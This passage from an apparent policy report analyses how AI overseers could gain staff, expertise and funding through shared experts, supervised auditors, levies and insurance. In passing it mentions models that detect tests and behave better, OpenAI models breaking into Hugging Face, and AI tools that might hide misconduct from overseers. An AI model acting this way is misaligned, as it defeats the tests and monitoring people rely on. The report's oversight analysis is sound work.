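Unannounced tests are also harder to arrange for AI models. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day, so the repeat visits were unannounced. An overseer can test a released model through an ordinary account without telling anyone, but it needs the developer's help to test a model that only the developer's employees use. The developer then knows about the test in advance, as PIP did. Even if the developer does nothing, the model may detect the test and behave better than usual.

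Someone also has to act on the audit's results. The EU AI Office can order changes and fine a developer, but CAISI can do neither. Customers and investors cannot react to findings that CAISI does not publish. In Gujarat, even accurate audit reports changed little at plants that did not expect a serious penalty.

AI developers could also be assigned auditors at random, but this would be less effective than in Gujarat because only a few organisations can examine the most advanced models. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A random draw among three or four auditors would still stop a developer from rejecting one it found too critical. However, the draw would have to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, which might leave only one or two.

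Paying AI auditors centrally would probably matter less than it did in Gujarat. METR tested Mythos 5.1 without pay, so it had no fee to lose, but it needs Anthropic's permission to test the next model. A rule that guaranteed such an auditor access for a fixed term, whatever it reported, would make it more independent than changing who pays it.

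## Can small overseers share lawyers and experts?

A small overseer needs specialists to repeat an auditor's tests or defend a decision in court, but it may need them for only a few months every few years. Permanent hires would have little to do, while specialists hired after a dispute begins may charge high fees and still have to learn the subject. Several small overseers can avoid both problems by sharing specialists. Learning how developers test their models takes a long time, but a specialist who has done so for one overseer can use that knowledge for the next.

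Suppose each of 20 towns has a dispute with a data-centre developer every ten years, and each dispute keeps a specialist lawyer busy for six months. Each town would need a lawyer only 5% of the time, but together the towns have enough work for one full-time lawyer. If disputes arise independently, two or more towns will need that lawyer at once about 26% of the time. With two lawyers, the towns would run short about 8% of the time. A pool of 200 towns with 15 lawyers would run short less than 5% of the time, with a quarter fewer lawyers per town. Larger pools are therefore cheaper and more reliable, unless something like a building boom causes many disputes at once.

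### Tax inspectors on loan

Tax Inspectors Without Borders, run by the OECD and the UN Development Programme, sends experienced auditors to work on live cases with tax officials in developing countries. Many cases concern transfer pricing, the prices that parts of the same multinational charge one another. If a mine sells ore worth $100 million to a sister company in a low-tax country for $80 million, a government that taxes profits at 30% loses $6 million in tax. To recover it, an auditor has to show what an independent buyer would have paid, which requires knowing both tax law and the ore market. In 2025 a visiting expert helped Ecuador with about nine mining cases, and 25 local auditors received training.

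Donors fund the programme, and 32 national tax administrations have provided experts. By the end of 2025, it had helped 71 developing countries collect an extra $2.72 billion, according to OECD/UNDP's *Tax Inspectors Without Borders Annual Report* (2026). The amount they assessed, meaning what tax offices said companies owed, was much larger:

| Region | Extra tax assessed | Extra tax collected | Collected as a share of assessed |
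|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | $5.45 billion | $2.20 billion | 40% |
| Asia and the Pacific | $1.00 billion | $318 million | 32% |
| Eastern Europe | $334 million | $79 million | 24% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | $880 million | $122 million | 14% |
| Total | $7.67 billion | $2.72 billion | 35% |

Some of the difference may be temporary, because companies can contest an assessment for years. But it also suggests that although a visiting auditor can strengthen a case, the country still needs lawyers to defend it and officials to collect the money.

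The totals come from the programmes' own reports since 2012 and include work done with partners such as the African Tax Administration Forum. Nobody knows how much of the $2.72 billion local auditors would have collected without help, and countries that ask for experts may already be trying harder to tax multinationals. OECD/UNDP put the return at $125 for every dollar spent, which implies a total cost of about $22 million. Even if 90% of the money would have come in anyway, the return would be $12.50 per dollar, so the programme is probably well worth its cost.

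Sharing experts can also build lasting skills. Egypt received its first visiting auditors in 2017 and became a partner administration in June 2025, so it can now help other countries.

### Cheap lawyers for trade disputes

The Advisory Centre on WTO Law provides the legal help that visiting tax auditors do not. It opened in Geneva in 2001 and is independent of the World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments challenge one another's trade barriers. The centre gives developing countries free legal advice and charges by the hour for help with disputes, from 40 Swiss francs for the poorest countries to 324 for the richest developing members. Richer governments, including Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden, have provided most of its funding. If two members face each other in a dispute, the centre can arrange outside lawyers for one of them.

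In 2004, with the centre's help, Bangladesh challenged an Indian duty on its car batteries. Bangladesh was the first least-developed country to bring a WTO case, and India dropped the duty before a ruling. The trade involved was small, so ordinary legal fees could easily have made the case not worth bringing.

Bown and McCulloch, in *Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law*, found that the centre had done little to bring new countries into WTO dispute settlement. But they found evidence that it may have helped countries bring more cases alone, pursue each one further and fight over smaller amounts of trade. This roughly fits the fight-or-settle calculation, since cheaper lawyers make smaller claims worth pursuing. However, the governments that used the centre may already have been the most willing to litigate.

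There is less evidence that shared lawyers help countries win. In trade disputes that developing countries took to a ruling between 1980 and 2010, countries with more efficient governments won more often. Experience of bringing cases and the size of a country's delegation in Geneva seemed to matter little. Much of that period came before the centre opened, so these results are weak evidence about its record.

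Bohanes and Garza conclude that the greatest obstacles to bringing cases now lie within developing countries themselves. Bohanes worked for the centre, which gave him some reason to blame other causes, but he also knew the cases well. A cheap lawyer in Geneva can't help an exporter who doesn't realise that a foreign duty may be illegal, or a ministry that is afraid of offending a large trading partner. Winning may not help much either, because the WTO's main sanction is to let the winner retaliate with its own trade barriers, which a small economy can rarely use effectively. In December 2019 the WTO's appeal body stopped working because the United States had blocked new appointments, so a losing government could appeal and leave the case unresolved.

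### Public money to oppose a utility

When an American electricity company asks a state commission to let it raise prices, each household may have only a few dollars at stake. States created consumer advocates because individual customers could not realistically take part in these complex cases, according to the National Council on Electricity Policy's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates*. An advocate is typically a public office with lawyers and economists who examine the company's figures, question its witnesses and propose a lower price. Because the same staff handle case after case, they are "repeat players" in Galanter's terms. State budgets or charges on utility bills usually pay for the office. Only five states had no advocate when the National Council on Electricity Policy (2022) described the system.

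Commissions decide how much profit a utility's shareholders may earn on their investment. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) found that this return was 0.45 percentage points lower in states with a consumer advocate, which reduced an average utility's operating income by $7.9 million, or 3.7%. Households also paid less relative to other customers. That may partly reflect costs shifted to businesses, but the lower return saves money for customers as a whole.

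Holburn and Vanden Bergh's *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* found that Democratic governments were more likely to create a consumer advocate when they were unsure of re-election, apparently to protect consumers from later governments. The same governments might also have appointed commissioners who favoured lower prices. Fremeth and colleagues adjusted for many differences between states, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

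California has a public advocate and also compensates private groups that take part in these cases. A group first tells the state's utilities commission that it intends to claim compensation, and shows that paying its own costs would cause serious financial hardship. It then hires lawyers and experts. After the commission decides the case, the group can recover their fees at market rates for work that made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, such as an argument the commission adopted. The utility pays the award and recovers the money from its customers.

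The scheme rewards useful work, but a group has to finance a long case itself and may get nothing back, so the scheme suits established organisations better than new ones. There is little evidence on how it affects prices. An award shows that the commission found an argument useful, but the commission might have reached the same decision without that argument.

### Standing experts for nuclear regulators

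Nuclear regulators often rely on permanent technical support organisations. Until 2025 France's regulator used the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), which had about 1,700 staff, more than three times as many as the regulator. The regulator sent IRSN nuclear companies' safety analyses. IRSN's engineers checked the calculations and gave an opinion, and the regulator made the decision. IRSN also did its own research, which kept its experts up to date between cases. Most of its money came from the state, and nuclear operators paid a compulsory contribution.

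At the new Flamanville reactor, parts of the steel vessel contained too much carbon, which can make steel brittle. The operator, EDF, ran a long series of tests. The regulator and IRSN reviewed the results, and in 2017 the regulator accepted the vessel on condition that EDF replaced the lid, which was too hard to inspect in use. Without its own experts, the regulator would have had to trust EDF's engineers or reject their work without being able to say what was wrong with it.

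In Germany, an organisation called GRS mainly advised the federal government, which paid it through contracts for particular projects. State authorities supervised the individual plants and usually hired experts from technical inspection companies called TÜVs. The plant's operator paid for this work, but the authority chose the expert, so the operator could not replace one it found too critical.

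It is hard to say how much safety these organisations have added, because serious nuclear accidents are too rare for a useful comparison and countries with large expert bodies also tend to have strict regulators. There is stronger evidence, from cases like Flamanville, that the organisations let a regulator question a company's technical claims.

Even a large expert body depends on the government. In January 2025, France merged IRSN into the regulator. The government expected the merger to speed up decisions as the country prepared to build more reactors, but opponents feared that the scientists would be less free to publish opinions the regulator found inconvenient.

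### Shared contracts for cities that buy AI

In 2023 San José, California, asked AI vendors about privacy and data use, but they were reluctant to answer. Other governments had the same problem, so the city organised what became the GovAI Coalition, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. About 50 agencies came to the first meeting. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*.

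The GovAI Coalition mainly shares documents. Its *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes a contract addendum with ten provisions on matters such as bias, human oversight and audits, as well as a plan for responding when an AI system goes wrong. The coalition also has an online hub for contract templates and cooperative purchasing agreements, as Andrews (2026) reported in *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*. A small town can use these documents at almost no cost, though a vendor may refuse to sign the addendum.

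The coalition's best-known document is the AI FactSheet, which asks vendors 23 questions about their systems. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets and found that 21 gave no performance results and 22 received the lowest possible score for what they disclosed about training data. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test.

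Vendors told the researchers that competitors could read their answers in the coalition's registry or through public records requests. Many vendors also build on another company's model and don't know how that company trained it. The coalition mostly checks whether a form is complete, so each city still has to judge the answers and ask for better ones. Sharing the questions saves work, but Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers.

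The coalition does not share lawyers. Its website says its documents are not legal advice and tells members to consult their own lawyers. A town that refuses a permit or cancels a contract would therefore have to pay for its own defence or hope its insurer helps, as Saline Township's did.

Volunteers have done most of the coalition's work. In April, San José decided to turn the coalition into an independent non-profit. The Packard Foundation gave $150,000 for the transition, less than half of what one technical employee costs CAISI in a year. Other foundations were interested but did not want to fund a government-backed body, according to San José Spotlight. The coalition also plans to earn money from events, training and private-sector sponsors, as Macasero reported in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role*.

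### Joint tests by AI safety institutes

The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) reports that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, with the UK as its coordinator.

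Its members have published three joint tests. The latest, in July 2025, studied AI agents, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes its two parts. Singapore led the first part, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information and used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The institutes used two AI models to grade the agents' behaviour, but people who checked the grades disagreed with one model about 23% of the time and with the other about 28%. In most languages, the models were more lenient than the people. Few institutes could have checked the grades in nine languages on their own.

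Britain led the second part, on hacking. Testers doubled the amount of text an agent could process in each attempt, but the agent solved almost no additional tasks. Another institute with a small computing budget could use that result to avoid paying for the higher limit, though a newer model might benefit more from it.

The network has also written guidance for outside evaluators. In 2026 France's institute published advice for testers with few resources, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The advice is to first establish which decision a test could change, then start with a cheap version and go further only if results justify it.

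The joint tests are not shared oversight of particular companies. The 2025 exercise focused on methods, and the published account does not name the models. Each institute still has to negotiate its own access to unreleased models. The EU waited three months for Mythos 5, although UK AISI, another member of the network, had tested Mythos models. Sharing legal defence is less urgent, because most of these institutes cannot issue orders that a developer would want to challenge. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found an AI safety institute or similar body in eleven of the twenty, but none with enforcement powers.

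### Who controls a shared body?

Members of a pool may contribute a lot but have little control. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the three joint tests. The institutes that led each test also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In 2025 Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking tests. But there is no record of it running a model in any of the joint tests, and others chose how to score its tasks.

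Canada, which is far richer than Kenya, has no record of running a model either, so money alone doesn't explain the division of work. Both countries may have preferred their roles. But if Kenya later wanted to test a chatbot for local kinds of fraud, its role in the exercises would not have given it the means. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least part of the work.

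An organisation can run its own tests without spending much. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of computing on advanced AI chips for a study of speech recognition. A foundation grant paid for the computing, and Sunbird kept control of the study's design and publication. Testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities would cost much more, but a small overseer may not need to do that itself.

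A shared body may also defer to its largest funders or strongest members. In February 2026 NIST said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. Any national institute might do the same, but those with more staff can write more of the network's drafts. The GovAI Coalition's 2024 rules kept companies off the board and gave them no vote, but if the coalition came to depend on money from AI vendors, it might still hesitate to publish a critical review of a sponsor's product. The Advisory Centre on WTO Law takes money from governments that its clients might sue, but those governments have no stake in most of its cases.

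When overseers share experts, an expert's mistakes or loyalties can affect all of them. If 200 towns use the same 15 lawyers, who hope to work for data-centre developers later, all 200 may get timid advice. In September 2026, more than 30 countries called for stronger controls on advanced AI and proposed exploring a new international institution. In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) argues instead for building expertise in many connected organisations, so that they can challenge both governments and companies. This would make it harder to influence every expert at once, but would save less money because each organisation would need its own staff.

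Shared experts may know too little about the places they serve. A lawyer who specialises in data centres might overlook an unusual clause in one town's zoning ordinance. In the 2025 joint test, the AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the network has no Indian member to check the grading in the first two. Tax Inspectors Without Borders reduces this problem by having its experts work with local auditors, who know the country's companies and stay after the experts leave.

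## What would close the gap in AI oversight?

CAISSI has enough work for a much larger permanent staff, so many proposals would expand public bodies like it. Other proposals would have private auditors do most of the testing under public supervision, or make developers pay for their own oversight.

### Larger public bodies

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the AI Action Plan. IFP reached this figure by listing those tasks, talking to people at AI evaluation organisations, and comparing its staffing estimates with those of similar bodies such as UK AISI.

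| Part of the budget | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing tests and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running tests | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, other overheads, contracts and computing | About $32 million |
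| Total | Up to $84 million |

The first four rows add up to $52 million, enough for about 150 people at IFP's flat rate of $350,000 each. IFP then adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, 10% for other overheads, and another 18% for outside contracts and computing. Those additions bring the total to about $74–79 million, which is most but not all of the estimate.

Even $84 million may be too little. IFP expects a set of tests to last many years before it needs a major update, which would free engineers for other work. But Mythos 5 did too well on METR's hardest tasks for them to reveal its limits, which suggests that some tests become too easy much sooner. On the other hand, IFP's flat rate overstates the cost of administrators, and other agencies could help build some of the tests.

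IFP also describes a minimal centre, costing $26 million, that could run basic tests for the most serious dangers but would have little contact with industry or other countries. The administration's request of $27 million for 2027 would roughly pay for this version. But the House Appropriations Committee considered a bill in May 2026 that would cut the budget of NIST, the centre's parent agency, by $160 million to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). NIST's leaders can move money between programmes, but after such a cut they would have to take it from laboratories that were already losing funds.

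In June, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would write the centre into law. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the centre's regular allocation but less than IFP's minimal budget. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

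Roll Call reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. But the committee gave the centre more to do, including work on standards for AI agents and on trends in AI systems that carry out AI research. The full House does not appear to have voted on the bill since. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

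A broader draft law from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would give the centre more support. Their Great American AI Act would provide $300 million over three years and let the centre pay specialists more than the usual government limits, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But it would also override many state AI laws, which one advocacy group called "a generational mistake". The draft could therefore strengthen the centre while taking powers away from other overseers, such as California's Attorney General.

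In July, lawmakers introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models and pushed for a committee vote in September, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

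Another way around government pay limits is a laboratory that the government funds but does not run directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes one that would advise the Commerce Department and recruit from the same pool as industry. It would avoid some civil-service rules, but the government would still have to pay for the higher salaries.

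The think tank Pour Demain wants the EU AI Office to have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030, Christoph reports. The 38 posts the Commission has proposed would bring the Office's two enforcement teams to about 110, and the Office would then have about three years to add another 50.

The cost would be modest. In 2025 the Commission spent about €310,000 per full-time employee on supervising large online platforms, including costs other than pay. At that rate, 160 people would cost about €50 million a year, close to the €46.5 million that Transformer gave as the whole Office's funding in 2025. The stronger objection is that the Office may be unable to hire that many people under its current, slow procedures.

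*Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, calls for Australia to spend up to A$100 million a year on its institute, instead of A$30 million over four years. It argues that Britain gets early access to models because its institute has 16 times as much money as Australia's. Expertise probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, but money doesn't guarantee access. The EU spends far more than Australia and still waited three months for access to Mythos 5.

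### Private auditors under public supervision

A public body needs fewer people if it supervises auditors instead of testing every model itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an "auditor of auditors" similar to the PCAOB, which inspects financial auditors' work. Suppose five developers each had four audits a year, and the body inspected all twenty at the PCAOB's average cost of about $400,000 per inspection. It would spend about $8 million a year, less than CAISSI's current allocation. AI audits could cost more to inspect, though, because auditors have no settled methods for some of the most important questions.

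The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and choose which auditor examines which developer. This would remove much of the auditor's incentive to please the client, as the pollution experiment in Gujarat did. The body could also support new auditors. Many existing ones are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

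The main weakness is that the fees would be voluntary, so the developers that most need an audit could stay out. Suppose accreditation is worth $20 million a year to a developer in extra sales, and a bad report would cost it $100 million. A developer with a 5% chance of a bad report would join because its expected loss is only $5 million, but one with a 30% chance would stay out because its expected loss is $30 million. Staying out would cost more if large customers or insurers insisted on an audit.

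Some states have begun to consider a similar system, in which government-licensed private organisations check whether AI systems meet public safety standards. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Neither measure requires a developer to submit a model.

The Great American AI Act draft would use such organisations for the most advanced models. CAISSI would license them, and they would alert the US Attorney General and participating states' attorneys general if a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat. The attorneys general could then ask a court to stop the developer or penalise it. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own proposals at about the same time:

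| Proposal, May–June 2026 | Who would test models | What CAISSI would set | Who could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Organisations that CAISSI licenses | Safety outcomes | A court, at an attorney general's request |
| Anthropic | Qualified independent evaluators, supported by licensing and pooled funding | Safety outcomes | The government |
| OpenAI | An auditor that the developer retains | Audit methods only | Nobody, because the government would only advise |

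These summaries come from Fathom, which has spent two years developing the licensing model and so has an interest in showing that others agree with it. The differences are still important, because under OpenAI's proposal an auditor would have to worry about losing its client, and even a damning report would not give the government power to stop a release.

Licensing does not remove that worry if developers can choose among competing organisations, much as medical device makers could choose a lenient certifier. Fathom accepts that competition suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones, and wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks.

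Private auditors also don't remove the need for public expertise. If CAISSI licensed them, someone there would have to know whether an applicant's hacking tests were any good. CAISSI would need fewer testers than a centre that examined every model itself, but they would have to be at least as skilled.

### The Supreme Court's effect on American options

The Federation of American Scientists favours supervised private auditors partly because two Supreme Court decisions have weakened independent federal agencies. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine that required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Under that doctrine, the Court had accepted the regulation that helped Citibank keep its late fees. Judges must now decide for themselves what an unclear law means.

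Suppose Congress required developers to prevent "catastrophic risk", and an agency decided that the phrase included large-scale hacking. A developer could ask a court to read the phrase more narrowly, and the court would not have to defer to the agency's interpretation. Judges still generally defer to an agency's findings of fact, such as what a model did in a test, so technical experts remain valuable, but the agency would also need better lawyers. Congress could prevent some of these disputes by defining the important terms itself or by expressly leaving particular decisions to the agency.

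*Slaughter*, which concerned President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, makes it harder for Congress to protect the heads of such agencies from removal. This weakens the case for an independent AI commission but changes little for CAISI, which never had that protection and issues no binding rules.

A federal clearinghouse would have the same problem, since a president who controlled its leaders could influence which auditors they accredited. The SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board even though the PCAOB is formally a private non-profit. Congress could limit such influence by writing random assignment and publication deadlines into the law. The Great American AI Act draft has another useful safeguard, since warnings would go to state attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss.

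### A levy on developers

Congress could pay for any of these bodies with an industry levy. New York's AI office belongs to the Department of Financial Services, which already bills banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them. The EU caps its fee on large platforms at 0.05% of worldwide profit. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise more, and developers would owe it even in years when they lost money.

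Such a levy would raise $5 million for every $10 billion of revenue, so the total depends mostly on which revenue counts. By Christoph's figures, Alphabet's worldwide turnover exceeds €300 billion, so the levy would collect at least €150 million (about $175 million) from Alphabet alone, twice what IFP wants for CAISSI. But most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising, and the company could reasonably complain if a specialist developer with equally powerful models paid far less.

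The table compares this with a levy on AI revenue only. An experienced public employee costs about $350,000 a year, and the last column uses an assumed cost of $1 million for someone comparable in industry. The AI revenue figures are also illustrative.

| Revenue that counts | Yearly levy | Staff at public cost | Staff at industry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's whole turnover | At least $175 million | 500 | 175 |
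| $100 billion of AI revenue across several developers | $50 million | 143 | 50 |
| $20 billion of AI revenue at one developer | $10 million | 29 | 10 |

These staff numbers are upper limits, because an overseer must also pay for computing and contractors. Even so, the levy on one developer with $20 billion of revenue would equal CAISI's entire regular allocation. The levy would have to apply to $168 billion of revenue to cover IFP's full $84 million.

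A levy this small would hardly affect a developer's prices or research. The more serious worry is that companies would gain a say in how the overseer spends the money, as drug companies did when they negotiated review deadlines with the FDA. Congress might also cut the overseer's public funding once the levy began, unless the law guaranteed a minimum, as the FDA's fee law does. Developers would be especially likely to sue if the formula counted revenue unrelated to AI.

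### AI tools for overseers

AI could also let the same number of people check more. Much of an evaluator's work is reading. IFP explains that evaluators search hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see, for example, whether the model failed a task because the question was faulty. AI safety institutes already use models to grade test results, and Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts in its search for break-ins.

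An AI system that marked 1% of those transcripts as suspicious would leave 92,000 for people to read. Six people each reading one a minute could finish them in about six and a half weeks, instead of the 14 years they would need for the full set.

It is harder to know what the system missed. Suppose the six people also read 3,000 of the unmarked transcripts, chosen at random, and found nothing wrong. They could then be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 of the unmarked transcripts contained a problem, which would still allow for as many as about 9,000 missed cases. An overseer could learn a great deal from such a sample about how often a model cheats, but would need a better way to search for one serious break-in.

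AI graders also make mistakes that people have to catch, as the safety institutes found in their 2025 joint test. An overseer can measure how much a grader misses by hiding known examples of bad behaviour among the transcripts and counting how many the grader finds.

The best models belong to the companies being examined. An overseer that used Claude to search Anthropic's records would have to trust Claude to report honestly any misconduct by itself or its successor. Anthropic would also control the price and could replace the version the overseer had checked. The overseer could instead use a competitor's model or run an open-weight model on its own computers. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. That may not matter for sorting routine records, but it could matter a lot if a more capable model were trying to hide something.

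Developers can use the same AI tools as overseers, often before anyone else has them. These tools may therefore increase an overseer's output without narrowing the gap, particularly if developers use them to build more models that need testing.

### Is capacity the wrong priority?

Some critics doubt that overseers most need money and staff, because an overseer without access to a model gains little from more analysts. For instance, the federal cybersecurity agency had no access to Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP. A law requiring developers to provide access could help more than a bigger budget, and it would cost the government very little.

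Once an overseer has access, a lack of staff can quickly limit how well it uses that access. The EU AI Office can now demand information from developers, but it has only about two people per company to deal with the answers. Access and capacity are each more useful with the other, so a legislature that provides only one should not expect much from it.

A lack of political will is harder to fix. ABC News reported that by August, members of Congress were asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its safety reports, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. An extra $74 million would not have changed the instruction to stop publishing, and might only have produced more reports that the public could not read.

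But political attention can arrive much faster than expertise. IFP describes how the White House hurriedly formed a task force after the release of Anthropic's Mythos, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an impromptu meeting. Officials could not have trained specialists in a few days. This is a good reason to build capacity even while political leaders show little interest in using it.

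Another objection is that stronger oversight helps the largest developers, because they can most easily afford to comply. A $2 million audit would cost 0.02% of a large company's $10 billion revenue, but 10% of a start-up's $20 million revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI support outside verification, which is consistent with this objection, although they may also want competent testers and clear rules.

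The objection applies more to compulsory audits than to a larger public testing centre, because a voluntary government test costs a start-up little or nothing. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies, as California does, and charge fees in proportion to revenue. But an exemption based only on revenue would leave some risk unchecked, because a small company could still build a dangerous model.

The last alternative is to make developers pay for the harm they cause and let insurers judge the risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $500 million safeguard would prevent it. A developer that had to pay for all the damage would expect to lose $1 billion without the safeguard, so it would buy the safeguard without a public official having to inspect the model first.

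This fails if the damage is greater than the developer can pay. A company worth $20 billion would expect to lose only $200 million, since it could not pay more than it owns, and would skip the safeguard. Compulsory insurance for the full $100 billion could restore the incentive, but insurers would have to be willing to sell it, and they have little experience to help them price such a disaster. For smaller and more frequent harms, they could learn from claims, much as they do with car insurance.

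Insurance would also shift part of the capacity gap to private insurers. They would need people who could tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and they would have to persuade developers to let those people examine the models. Insurers would at least have good reason to hire capable people, because they would lose money if those people were wrong. Victims would still need lawyers and technical experts to prove that a particular model had harmed them, and few could match a large developer's legal budget.
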